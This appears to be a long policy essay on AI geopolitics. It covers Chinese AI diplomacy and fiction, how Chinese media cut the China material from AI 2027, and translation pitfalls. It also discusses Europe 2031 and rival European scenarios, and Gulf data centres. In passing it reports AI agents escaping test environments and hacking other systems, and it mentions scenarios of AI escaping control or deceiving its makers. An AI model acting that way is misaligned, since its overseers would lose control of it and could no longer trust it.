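Xi gives third countries a definite place in the future he describes. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founders reportedly include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. The next day, in his first keynote at the World AI Conference, Xi presented the organisation as a milestone. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

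The training places come to about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, so the organisation's early importance will probably be diplomatic. Graylin thinks China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. But he expects the organisation's actual work on skills, data and affordable computing power to complement a fund that the UN secretary-general has proposed. He would rather Western governments took part as observers than stayed away.

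More broadly, Xi promises openness. Kristy Loke, Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author, reads his speech as implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. China would share models, know-how and infrastructure, and gain customers and ideas in return. Chinese developers need those customers because text-based AI earns little at home and a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. This gives foreign buyers some influence, though Xi's plan, like OpenAI's scenarios, mainly leaves them to accept or decline an offer.

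The openness may also have limits. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they were under no pressure to stop publishing weights, but Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that same month that Beijing was considering export controls on its most advanced models. Graylin suggested that the laboratories might not have been told yet, that officials might disagree, or that the restrictions might be narrower than a general end to open weights. If Beijing did hold back its best models, countries that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it but might not get newer ones.

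### Ten stories set in 2041

*AI 2041* (2021), by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, and the science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan, is probably the best-known Chinese fiction about AI's near future among English readers. Chen wrote its ten stories in Chinese, and Lee added an essay on the technology in each.

Only one story is set in mainland China and only one in the United States. In Mumbai, a family gets cheap insurance in return for its data, and the insurer's AI tries to keep the daughter away from a boy because his low caste makes him a statistical risk. In Lagos, a young video maker comes under pressure to make a political deepfake. A gamer in Sri Lanka steers cars remotely through emergencies. Other stories are set in Japan, South Korea, Qatar and Australia.

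The technology in these stories is powerful, and in one of them a vengeful scientist kills people with swarms of drones. But AI never takes over, and no country wins a race. In 2021 Lee doubted that AGI would arrive by 2041, which looks far too cautious given the models released since, so the stories are of little use for forecasting frontier AI. They do show a way to write about AI in which people in Nigeria or India make the important decisions, because the stakes are a marriage, a job or an election.

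### Is there a Chinese *AI 2027*?

None of these works is a dated, step-by-step scenario like *AI 2027*. The official plans set dates but don't describe events, and Wu's speech describes a sequence of undated events. Chen's stories have characters and plots, but each stands alone, and together they don't explain how the world got to 2041. A Chinese scenario of this kind could still exist on WeChat, in a forum or on one of the country's huge web-fiction sites. Foreign specialists could easily have missed it, because they read those sources far less closely than government plans and executives' speeches.

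If such scenarios really are rare, censorship is one possible reason. Afra Wang recalls that Chinese founders stopped describing grand futures after 2020, when Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised the regulators and the authorities then halted the share sale of Ant, its finance affiliate. The head of the delivery company Meituan got into trouble for posting an old poem that people read as criticism of the state. Wu and Yang discuss superintelligence openly, so the subject isn't taboo, but writing about the politics would be much more dangerous. *AI 2027* shows Chinese leaders weighing an invasion of Taiwan, and one of its endings includes a coup in Beijing, neither of which a writer in China could easily publish.

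Chinese institutions may matter as well. A small non-profit produced *AI 2027*, with help from a community of bloggers and forecasters who had argued about superintelligence for years. Wang notes that China has no public figure like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who popularised the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and no funder like Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supports research on that danger. Many Chinese experts on AI policy work in state institutes and universities. If they do write detailed accounts of a crisis, they may send them to officials rather than publish them.

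Chinese writers may also see AGI as one goal among several, or expect superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would give them little reason to narrate the future month by month. Wang describes an AGI "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who constantly use the term without believing in AGI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wu believes in superintelligence, or talks as if he does, and still gave no dates.

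If censorship is the main obstacle to AI scenarios that give dates for events, Chinese-speaking writers in Taiwan, Singapore or California should already be producing them. If expectations about AI matter more, such scenarios should become common inside China as its companies' models do more of their own development, though they would probably leave out the Politburo.

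## How forecasts pass, or fail to pass, between languages

Chinese readers who want a story about superintelligence with specific dates can read an American one, *AI 2027*. It came out on 3 April 2025, and people in mainland China could open its website without special software. Chinese summaries appeared within a day, but many of them left out China.

### What Chinese summaries left out

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, compares nine Chinese items about the scenario with the original. The items, most from 4 to 7 April, were found by searching news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, partly with an AI research tool.

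Four of the nine dropped the rivalry with the United States. The most prominent came from AI Era, a technology account on the messaging app WeChat, and also ran on Sina Finance and on The Paper, a state media site. Its timeline included the automation of programming and the arrival of AGI in July 2027, but no event involving China. Summaries on Tencent News and a small personal site made similar cuts. A video account posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, and the excerpt ended before the part about the race with China.

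The other five items kept some of the politics. The blogger Liu Wei, who may live outside China, described Chinese spies stealing an American model, but called China "East Big". The most faithful retelling even mentioned Taiwan. Its author had labelled the scenario science fiction, and two weeks later the retelling had 24 views. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, many commenters complained that the scenario was biased against China, and some suspected it was meant to influence American policy.

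In *AI 2027*, competition between the US and China leads both to cut corners on safety despite warning signs. AI Era's timeline leaves out China, so its readers learned when AI might escape human control but not why anyone would take the risk.

A larger study, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), followed a year later. For it, a researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western texts: *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Adolescence of Technology*. The last is a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the dangers of powerful AI.

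| Western text | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US–China competition | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | over 20 | 60% | over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | over 20 | 18% | over 1 million |
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | not reported separately | hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | not reported separately | hundreds of thousands |
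| All four | 61 | 43% | – |

About 85% of the sources took no position on the text they described. Some translations removed specific references to the Chinese Communist Party. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities".

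The difference between 60% and 18% may have as much to do with the form of the two texts as with political sensitivity. China is part of the plot of *AI 2027*, so the story is hard to retell without mentioning it. But an editor can cut a paragraph from Amodei's essay and the rest still makes sense.

Both samples are good evidence that these omissions were common in public posts. They are weaker evidence of how common, because each sample had only about 21 sources, so 60% is 13 articles and 18% is four. The sources also weren't independent. Several early items gave the 71-page scenario's length as 76 pages, an error their authors had probably copied from each other. A later search would have missed any bolder posts that censors had deleted.

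The samples also can't show who made the cuts. Both studies suggest self-censorship, and AI Frontiers adds that editors may have expected readers to care more about technology than geopolitics. A column from Taiwan, where mainland censorship doesn't apply, offers slight evidence for the second explanation. A Business Weekly columnist summarised *AI 2027* that April and later posted an English version under the LessWrong study. The column covers deceptive AI and safety budgets but mentions neither DeepCent nor the danger to Taiwan. One of the study's readers suggested examining Western coverage the same way, which would show how much any journalist leaves out when summarising 71 pages.

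The two studies differ on the size of the audience. The LessWrong study found little engagement, while AI Frontiers estimated more than a million readers for *AI 2027* alone. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, since the earlier study covered only a few days and had no readership figures for Sina Finance or The Paper. Neither study shows whether officials read the scenario or what they said about it in private.

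### Who translates Chinese writing into English

A few organisations and newsletters do much of the translating from Chinese into English, and they concentrate on official documents. The State Council issued its AI plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) was online by 1 August. DigiChina, now at Stanford University, also asks specialists to comment on new policies, as in its *Forum* on technology in the latest Five-Year Plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, translates plans, technical standards and scientists' essays. Interpret: China, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, publishes excerpts, including passages on military reform, supply chains and soft power from the party study guide *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*. Concordia AI looks for work on safety and has compiled a database of Chinese research papers about the risks of frontier models.

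These translators often choose the same texts. When the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, CSET translated the official report as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), DigiChina assembled a panel of experts to interpret it, and AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quoted another translation, by the newsletter writer Bill Bishop. CSET has also translated a party proposal that Xinhua had already published in English. A second translation is useful for checking the first, but the same effort could have gone into a text not yet available in English.

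Selecting passages can also hide an important sentence in a widely read document. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, and issued a 50-page decision with 300 reforms. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise selected the main technology passages for the newsletter ChinaTalk and found four mentions of AI, including one about safety. *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary*, a selection in the newsletter Geopolitechs, covers the economy, innovation and foreign investment in detail but leaves out the safety clause, which is in a section on national security.

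Military writing is a more serious gap. *PLA Daily Translation*, a forum post, translates into English an article about AGI and war from the Chinese army's newspaper. The post notes that Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that China isn't racing to superintelligence, has acknowledged that he can't see into its defence sector. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on civilian evidence, and most of the English translations a reader might use to check it are also of civilian sources.

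### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. In English, "AI safety" usually refers to preventing accidents and loss of control, while "AI security" suggests protection against attackers or threats to the state. A translator has to choose one, and readers of the translation seldom know that the original word could mean either.

The Third Plenum's clause uses *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security", twice: 加强网络安全体制建设,建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English translation uses "cybersecurity" in the first half and, in the second, says the party will create oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates the second half more literally: "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The grammar would equally allow "AI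 security".

Sheehan interprets the clause from its context, a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. The party discusses AI-generated content in a different section, so he is confident that this clause isn't about censoring chatbots. It seems to concern large-scale threats to the public, but he can't tell which ones. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

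In other documents, *anquan* is mainly political. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version called "safety and security". Some Western researchers took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed about catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this, citing standards that ten of the signatories helped draft. The standards list 31 risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must also keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. A set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

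Both readings can be right, because the documents come from different authorities and have different purposes. The standards show that a Chinese model could pass an *anquan* test without anyone checking whether it would deceive its makers, but not that a Chinese scientist who writes about losing control of AI is really talking about politics. This matters for a scenario like *AI 2040*, whose plot depends on Beijing sharing some of Washington's fears, because many official Chinese mentions of "AI safety" come from rules about censorship and aren't evidence of those fears.

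Translators differ on how to render the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think tank's white paper uses "security". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the final standard for generative AI, uses "safety" in the title and "safety and security" in the introduction. Sheehan writes "safety/security" when he can't tell which is meant, which is awkward to read but lets readers see the ambiguity.

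### How general is general AI?

A similar problem affects 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which appears in the Five-Year Plan and can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* also lists "general artificial intelligence" as a translation, and translation software sometimes produces "universal AI".

Even people at CSET disagree about whether 通用人工智能 should be translated as "AGI". The centre's translator avoided "AGI" in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Zhu, the scientist behind Wuhan's social simulator, because Chinese writers usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human thinking. But two CSET analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, told Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese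 documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. Chinese writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. The researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel helped to popularise as AGI.

The surrounding text helps somewhat in interpreting the clause. In *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual version that the newsletter Sinocism produced with Anthropic's Claude, planners want to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence". The next sentence of the Chinese calls for 通用大模型, "general large models", to develop alongside specialised models for particular industries. Elsewhere in the plan, *tongyong* describes electronic components and satellite computers, and plainly means "general-purpose".

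These other uses favour the modest reading. The order of the two sentences favours a more ambitious one, because the planners treat general-purpose models as something China already has and 通用人工智能 as something it must still find a way to reach. They probably meant a more capable kind of AI than today's models. Nothing in the clause suggests a machine that outthinks everyone, though "AGI" can easily give an American reader that impression.

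### What machine translation has changed

Software can now translate a whole Five-Year Plan quickly and cheaply, but it still makes mistakes that matter. Claude translated one clause on computing power, 论证建设超大规模智算集群, as the "demonstration and construction" of ultra-large computing clusters. In Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*, another English translation, China will conduct feasibility studies for building them, which is the usual sense of 论证 in a planning document. An analyst looking for a Chinese Manhattan Project could easily mistake a study for a construction programme. Claude also mistranslated the term for cruise ships as liquefied natural gas carriers. Sinocism prints the Chinese beside the English, but only readers who know Chinese, and so least need the translation, can use it to catch such errors.

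Other translations have faults too. In Euclera's translation, China is "actively exploring" paths to general AI, but the Chinese has no word for "actively". When fortyeridania's forum post *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) drew attention to the State Council's plan, the cryptographer Wei Dai found errors in an English translation and retranslated part of the plan.

An accurate translation can still mislead a reader who lacks the background. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quoted a reasonable English translation of a clause in the plan and presented it as a declaration that China would build AGI. Another user warned against drawing conclusions from a machine translation alone. The original poster later added that five-year plans usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders, so the new clause could commit resources in a way the 2017 plan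 hadn't, even though that plan used the same term. Readers need this background to judge how much the clause matters, but the plan's text doesn't include it.

Translation doesn't guarantee an audience either. The LessWrong post found only one full Chinese version of *AI 2027*, which was translated by Google's Gemini and had 105 views. The Zhihu discussion had 155,480 views, nearly 1,500 times as many, and its participants seem to have read the English original. AI Era reached a large audience by reducing the scenario to a short list of dates under an alarming headline. Official Chinese plans, by contrast, have no characters or plot to make English readers pass them on, even in a perfect translation.

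Trust matters more when readers ask a chatbot for a summary instead of reading a translation. Waight (2026) shows that powerful institutions, including states that control the media, influence the text that commercial language models learn from, with China as the main case. The choice of model can also matter. When China Media Project asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two named none and praised the government's efforts, while the third recommended some but added official ones. Someone who asked these models to summarise a debate about Chinese AI policy might get a summary in fluent English that leaves out the disagreement.

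Translation software has removed much of the language barrier between Chinese and English for a patient reader. It is now usually harder to know which document to read, and how much weight to give a sentence in it, than to translate the text into English.

### Beyond Chinese and English

Neither coverage study looked at Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, French or any African language, and their findings may not apply to them. China has specialist AI accounts with millions of followers, and Chinese writers have political reasons to cut particular passages. A Nigerian or Indian reader may read *AI 2027* in English, which would make a count of local-language summaries a poor measure of its influence.

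Some Chinese policy is at least nominally available in these languages. The legal portal that hosts China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017) has a menu of 20 languages, including Arabic, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish, but not Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. The menu doesn't show whether the translations are good or whether anyone reads them.

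Translating through English can also introduce a distinction between safety and security that direct translation from Chinese would avoid. Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* cover both meanings, much as *anquan* does. An English translator has to choose between them, and a Brazilian official who reads the English version sees only the meaning the translator chose.

Researchers could easily repeat AI Frontiers' method in other languages, looking for different omissions. Arabic and Portuguese summaries of *AI 2027*, for example, might omit or open with its sentence about the growing irrelevance of the Middle East, Africa and South America.

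## Europe as regulator, bystander or contender

In *AI 2027*, European leaders hold summits that change nothing and never get the independent AI effort they hope for. Writers who focus on Europe give it a larger role. Some expect American companies to follow European rules, and others think Europe could build or host advanced AI itself. *Europe 2031* describes how Europe could fail at both and become a bystander.

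### Rules for other people's models

Europe's power as a regulator comes from its large, rich market, because companies that want to sell in the EU have to obey its law. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the AI Act now lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

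The Commission seems willing to use these powers. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research. A similar gap keeps the EU ignorant in Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain doesn't release its best models in Europe. If the Commission can investigate what happens inside a laboratory, it has a power that it lacks in that scenario.

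The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global safety baseline. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have already signed the code.

All this depends on the companies wanting European customers. Juijn and colleagues imagine that by 2029 they hardly do, because computing power is so scarce that the companies can use at home whatever they don't sell to Europe. A commenter called pmanen, responding to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by Sarah, a doctoral researcher, thinks instead that AI companies are desperate for steady revenue, which makes Europe's large single market a strength.

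They disagree about whether chips or customers will be scarcer. In mid-2026 chips were scarcer, and Anthropic was signing emergency deals for more computing power. But the technology-policy writer Frederike Kaltheuner cites projections that $4 trillion to $8 trillion will go into AI infrastructure by 2031, and central banks have warned of a sharp market correction. If sales fell short of that investment, companies with idle data centres would find it much harder to leave the European market.

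A regulator can also fail without foreign pressure. In *Brussels 2031*, a parody on Tim Hwang's website, the American laboratories tire of European litigation and release an "EU-mode". Its knowledge stops in 2027, it pauses before replying, and it answers only in PDF files. European regulators use Swiss SIM cards to reach the normal version. The Commission then reprimands the laboratories for giving Europeans a worse service, citing the same rules that required it. By the end, Europe has 700 strategy documents and 11 working data centres. The parody borrows Caroline and Christian, the main characters of *Europe 2031*, but it mocks EU procedure more than it mocks the scenario.

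### How Europe becomes a bystander

Seven people wrote the first version of *Europe 2031*, published in June 2026, and Maximilian Negele had joined the list as an eighth by August. The group includes Daan Juijn of Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank; Judith Dada, a venture capitalist who advises the German government; and Michiel Bakker, who works at MIT and Google DeepMind. It formed partly through Dada's posts on X. The journalist Tom Chivers turned the group's scenario into a story. According to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the group worked mostly in its free time and took no money from the AI industry.

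The events in *Europe 2031* up to June 2026 are real, apart from the characters' private lives. Caroline is the trade official in Brussels, and Christian Vogt is a German friend who runs an AI start-up in California and texts her the bad news. From August 2026 the story is speculation, and the leading AI companies are invented: Atlas in the United States, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China. An earlier draft had two branches, "The Drift" and "The Fight". The published version follows only the decline and leaves the alternative to an epilogue and a list of proposals.

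The turning point comes in August 2026, when the German chancellor returns from San Francisco convinced that AI is about to change everything. The French president and the head of the Commission agree. Their technical advisers want to free data-centre builders and the rest of the hardware industry from regulation, but their political advisers warn that voters dislike AI and might vote the governments out. The leaders follow the political advice. In September they announce €2 billion for a research institute and four more "gigafactories", which are large AI data centres. They also back a law that would require critical public services to run entirely on European clouds and European AI by 2032.

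The plan is popular, but it leaves Europe more exposed. In June 2027 Zimo releases an open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. Criminals use it to lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their systems. Organisations that have switched to European suppliers suffer most, because Helios is far behind Atlas in cyber defence. Washington and Beijing then restrict the release of open models. The attacks slow down, but Europe has lost its main alternative to buying from America.

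In 2028 Washington forces the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling and servicing its older machines in China. The Dutch seek a joint response with Japan and South Korea, but both countries refuse to discuss one because they rely on American military support. Europe also gains less from AI than America does, because it owns few of the AI companies, adopts the technology more slowly and reorganises its firms even more slowly. By August its economy is growing at 1.6% a year, compared with 3.8% in America. Some Europeans let AI agents do most of their work and take up gardening, while their employers pay for both the agents and the workers' salaries.

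In this scenario, the US government starts rationing AI in April 2029. About 100 countries, including most of Europe, may together use no more than 25% of America's frontier AI services. European customers were already using almost that much, so sharing the quota roughly halves their supply. The Netherlands, which gets unrestricted access, is among the countries that later vote against retaliating.

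In 2030 Atlas, now worth $13 trillion, offers to buy Germany's largest carmaker and convert its factories to build robots. Berlin blocks the sale. Within 72 hours the White House announces huge tariffs on European cars, and three weeks later Berlin accepts a sale presented as a partnership. Tax revenue falls across Europe while the cost of welfare and debt rises. Chinese state lenders offer cheap loans to Portugal, Greece and Spain, and the euro comes under pressure.

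This leads to the Washington meeting that opens the story. The United States wants control of ASML and threatens to cut Europe off from American AI. China threatens to restrict rare metals and robots if the Dutch agree. European leaders can side with Washington, side with Beijing or refuse both, and the six in the room want different things. An AI listening through two American officials' earpieces knows their secrets. In the corridor, one leader asks Caroline which choice worries her most. She replies that refusing both would only look like keeping their options open, and that it has to be the Americans. The story doesn't reveal what they decide.

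In the epilogue, set in June 2034, Caroline lives in New Mexico, where an AI interviews her for a history project that Christian is funding. At first she blames institutions and incentives, and wonders whether any government could have acted and survived. When the interviewer doubts that she believes this, she admits she is furious with Europe's leaders for lacking courage when they had already broken plenty of rules during Covid and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

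Each chapter also compares American and European computing power. The United States has 12.4 times as much as Europe in January 2025 and 12.3 times as much in March 2031, by which time Europe's own computing power has grown to about 13 times its starting level. Europe loses influence even though the gap hasn't widened, because its economy comes to depend on services that another government can withdraw and its members disagree whenever they have to respond.

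### Fifteen per cent of the world's computing power

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) makes five recommendations. The first is to build tens of gigawatts of computing power on European soil, in special economic zones with fast permits and with American companies as partners. The second is a coalition of the Netherlands, Germany, France and countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which could bargain together for access to AI or for safer models. The third is Danish-style labour laws, which make dismissal easier and support people who lose their jobs. The fourth is investment in robotics and industrial AI, and the fifth is a positive vision of what AI could do for society, which the authors admit they haven't supplied.

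*Europe 2031*'s compute forecast sets a target for the first recommendation of 15% of the world's AI computing power in Europe by 2031, instead of slightly more than 5%. It forecasts a world total of about 373 gigawatts, so Europe would need about 56. In the forecast, companies build almost 21 gigawatts there anyway, so the new policy would have to attract about 35. Most of that would otherwise have gone to the United States, whose share would fall by about nine percentage points.

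In the epilogue, Caroline explains how she would have brought more computing power to Europe. American companies had money but little time, and opening a data centre a month earlier was worth billions to them. Europe could have cut the wait for permits from two years to three months and reused the grid connections of closed power stations. With 15% or even 20% of the world's computing power, it could have served most of its own customers, and Washington would have been afraid to lose so much capacity.

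Some recent decisions count against this. Before the speculative part begins, Juijn and colleagues write that the cloud company Fluidstack dropped plans for a gigawatt-scale site near Paris, and that OpenAI retreated from a large British project because of regulation. These cases suggest that faster permits would help, but also that companies can easily build elsewhere.

It is also unclear who in Europe would hold the leverage. The forecast gives France 37% of European capacity in 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. AI World, which tracks European projects, finds that the ten largest account for more than half of planned capacity. Norway and Britain aren't in the EU. A larger European share could divide Europe as easily as strengthen it, since in the story the Scandinavian countries use their data centres to bargain without Brussels.

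### The price of being wrong

Kaltheuner agrees that EU policy has been slow and indecisive, but she thinks *Europe 2031* depends on several uncertain premises. One is that AI will transform the economy within years, although the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even transformative technologies spread slowly. Another is that the best models will stay well ahead, but Epoch AI estimates that their lead has shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. A third is that this lead will be worth a lot of money, both to the companies that own the models and to the countries that use them.

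She calls the ban on open models a plot device, because China would give up its best means of winning foreign customers and nobody could recall the weights already published. Beijing's behaviour so far fits her view better than the scenario. Reports in July 2026 said China was considering export controls on its most advanced models, but AsiaOne reported that the draft published in October exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

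Kaltheuner calculates that running 55 gigawatts of computing power continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024. To attract the investment needed, European governments would probably have to offer tax breaks, weaker environmental rules and guaranteed power. They would also compete with Canada, Japan and the other countries they want as coalition partners for a limited supply of chips.

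A simple calculation helps to sort these objections. Let *p* be the probability that the scenario's premises are true, *r* the chance that the data centres would then protect Europe, *L* the loss they would prevent and *C* their full cost. They are worth building if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 30% and *L* is ten times *C*, for example, *r* must be above one third. Juijn and colleagues could therefore concede that their scenario is unlikely and still defend the data centres as insurance, but that defence fails if the data centres wouldn't protect Europe.

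Several critics argue that hosting American data centres wouldn't strengthen Europe. Pmanen asks how a data centre in Ireland or the Netherlands would make Europe stronger if its chips, models and operator were all American. Kaltheuner points out that in the story, Washington rations AI by executive decision when computing power runs short. She doubts that a promise of access would survive such a shortage.

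Europe's leverage in the proposal comes from having AI hardware under its jurisdiction. In the 2029 scenario, losing European customers would barely hurt the American companies, but losing 15% of the world's AI chips during a shortage would do them serious harm. Europe could therefore threaten to take over the machines if Washington cut off the models. This leverage is real but dangerous to use, because Europe would be left with chips and no frontier model to run on them. American companies might also refuse to build in Europe if they saw the threat coming. The proposal looks stronger if Europe also keeps usable models of its own, though these are a much lower priority in the proposal.

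Sarah worries instead that more data centres would speed up AI development and distract governments from slowing it down. The compute forecast partly addresses this. Chip factories are already producing almost as much as they can, so building data centres in Europe would mostly move capacity from elsewhere, although faster permits might bring some of it into use sooner. The authors also say that AI could lead to human extinction and that a stronger Europe could do more to prevent this. Caroline says she would have slowed AI development so that society and safety research could keep up, but Europe didn't have the power to do so.

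Pmanen thinks the scenario goes wrong earlier, by accepting that there is a race with one winner. Europe has better relations with the United States and China than they have with each other, and it has wealth and industry to offer both. In most contests between two powers, a country in that position can benefit from not choosing a side. In *Europe 2031*, being courted by both is a disaster, and even ASML becomes a reason for Washington to move against Europe. *Europe 2031* does suggest that mediating between the United States and China might turn out to be its proposed coalition's most important role. The story shows that this would be difficult, because a government can play two powers off against each other only if it knows what it wants, and the six leaders in Washington don't agree.

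### Contending from behind

Other European scenarios give Europe more options because they make different assumptions about technology or about its rivals. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses and how few developers control it. In "The Plateau", models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026 and American investment stalls. Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 smaller, cheaper ones run locally and serve particular languages and communities. In reality, AI progressed rapidly in 2026 and American investment kept growing, so Europe didn't get this opportunity.

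CFG doesn't count on a plateau in AI progress, though. Its *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* argues that time to shape AI is running out, and asks governments to hire more technical experts and make policy faster. CFG also proposes a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power for frontier work. This is more ambitious than *Europe 2031*, which says Europe probably can't compete in large language models any more.

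In *White flag festival*, the Dutch institute Clingendael imagines a Europe that has chosen to depend on foreign AI. In 2029, the EU runs on American AI and Russia on Chinese AI. A new version of ChatGPT lets Tesla's humanoid robots look after children, and the extra demand for electricity causes blackouts in the Netherlands and several other countries. Russia fares worse. Beijing is unhappy with the Russian economy and attaches new conditions to Russia's access to AI and robots, while software updates from Huawei and others give China oversight of Russian systems. Europe's choice of supplier therefore matters in this scenario. The blackouts also illustrate a risk of any plan to add 480 terawatt-hours of electricity demand.

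| Work | Europe's position | What it can do that it can't in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues, the story | Dependent on American AI but home to ASML | Give or refuse control of ASML |
| Juijn and colleagues, the proposals | Host to 15% of the world's AI computing power | Threaten to withhold that capacity, and mediate between the superpowers |
| CFG, "The Plateau" | Close to a frontier that has stopped moving | Compete with small, local models |
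| Clingendael | A customer of American companies | Choose which power to depend on |
| The CEPS exercise | One of two imagined Europes in 2045 | Choose policies now that lead to the better one |

Kaltheuner's alternative is more modest than catching up with the leaders. European developers could train smaller models or adapt open ones that are already close to the frontier. Governments could insist on being able to change suppliers and become early customers of European cloud companies, which won't buy AI hardware without demand and can't attract demand without the hardware. The ransomware chapter of *Europe 2031* is the best argument against this approach. A slightly worse model may be fine for summarising documents in a town hall, but a hospital needs defences at least as good as the attackers' tools. Governments could buy European AI for summarising documents and American AI for defending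 hospitals, but the all-European law in the story would forbid this.

Official plans have become more ambitious since *Europe 2031* came out. In early 2025 the Commission wanted four or five gigafactories for €20 billion. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, its president spoke of seven for about €30 billion. That is less than 4% of what the large American cloud companies were investing in 2026 alone, by Juijn and colleagues' estimate. Later that month, EUbusiness reported that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI had proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030, a year earlier than *Europe 2031* proposes. The envoy may not have taken the number from the scenario, but Kaltheuner had already noticed the scenario's recommendations catching on in closed-door meetings.

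More gigafactories won't help much if nobody uses them. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, argues that the Commission has concentrated on supplying computing power and neglected demand. It suggests either signing up one or a few very large customers for each site or serving many small ones. An essay from the National University of Singapore (NUS) also argues that the EU should tie public investment to deployment instead of paying for another round of pilots. AI World notes that many details of the gigafactories are still undecided, and that most of the chips in use in 2026 will be outdated for training large models by 2031.

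The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known contender in language models. It raised €1.7 billion in 2025, mostly from ASML, and another €830 million in 2026. OpenAI raised about 150 times that second amount in a single round the same year. In June 2026, amid rumours that SpaceX might buy Mistral, Christian tells Caroline that European frontier AI is finished. Mistral released Large 4 in October, so it hasn't given up on large models. The best American and Chinese models are still ahead, but a European government that runs Large 4 on its own hardware can keep using it whatever the US government decides.

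## The Gulf states as hosts and funders of computing power

European governments want more data centres but are short of fast permits, spare electricity and public money. The rich Gulf monarchies, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, have more of all three. They lack chips, which they buy from American companies under rules that Washington can change. In 2025 the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to those chips. In 2026 Iran attacked data centres in the UAE.

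### What the Gulf has to offer

Gulf rulers can direct land, electricity and state capital to projects that private investors would refuse. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) argues that analysts who look only at market data therefore underestimate how fast these countries could build. The paper notes that in the United States, a power line from Wyoming to the Southwest took more than 15 years to go from proposal to groundbreaking. It also cites an estimate that the country has added only about 1 gigawatt of generating capacity a year since 2010. Abu Dhabi plans to use about 5 gigawatts for one AI project.

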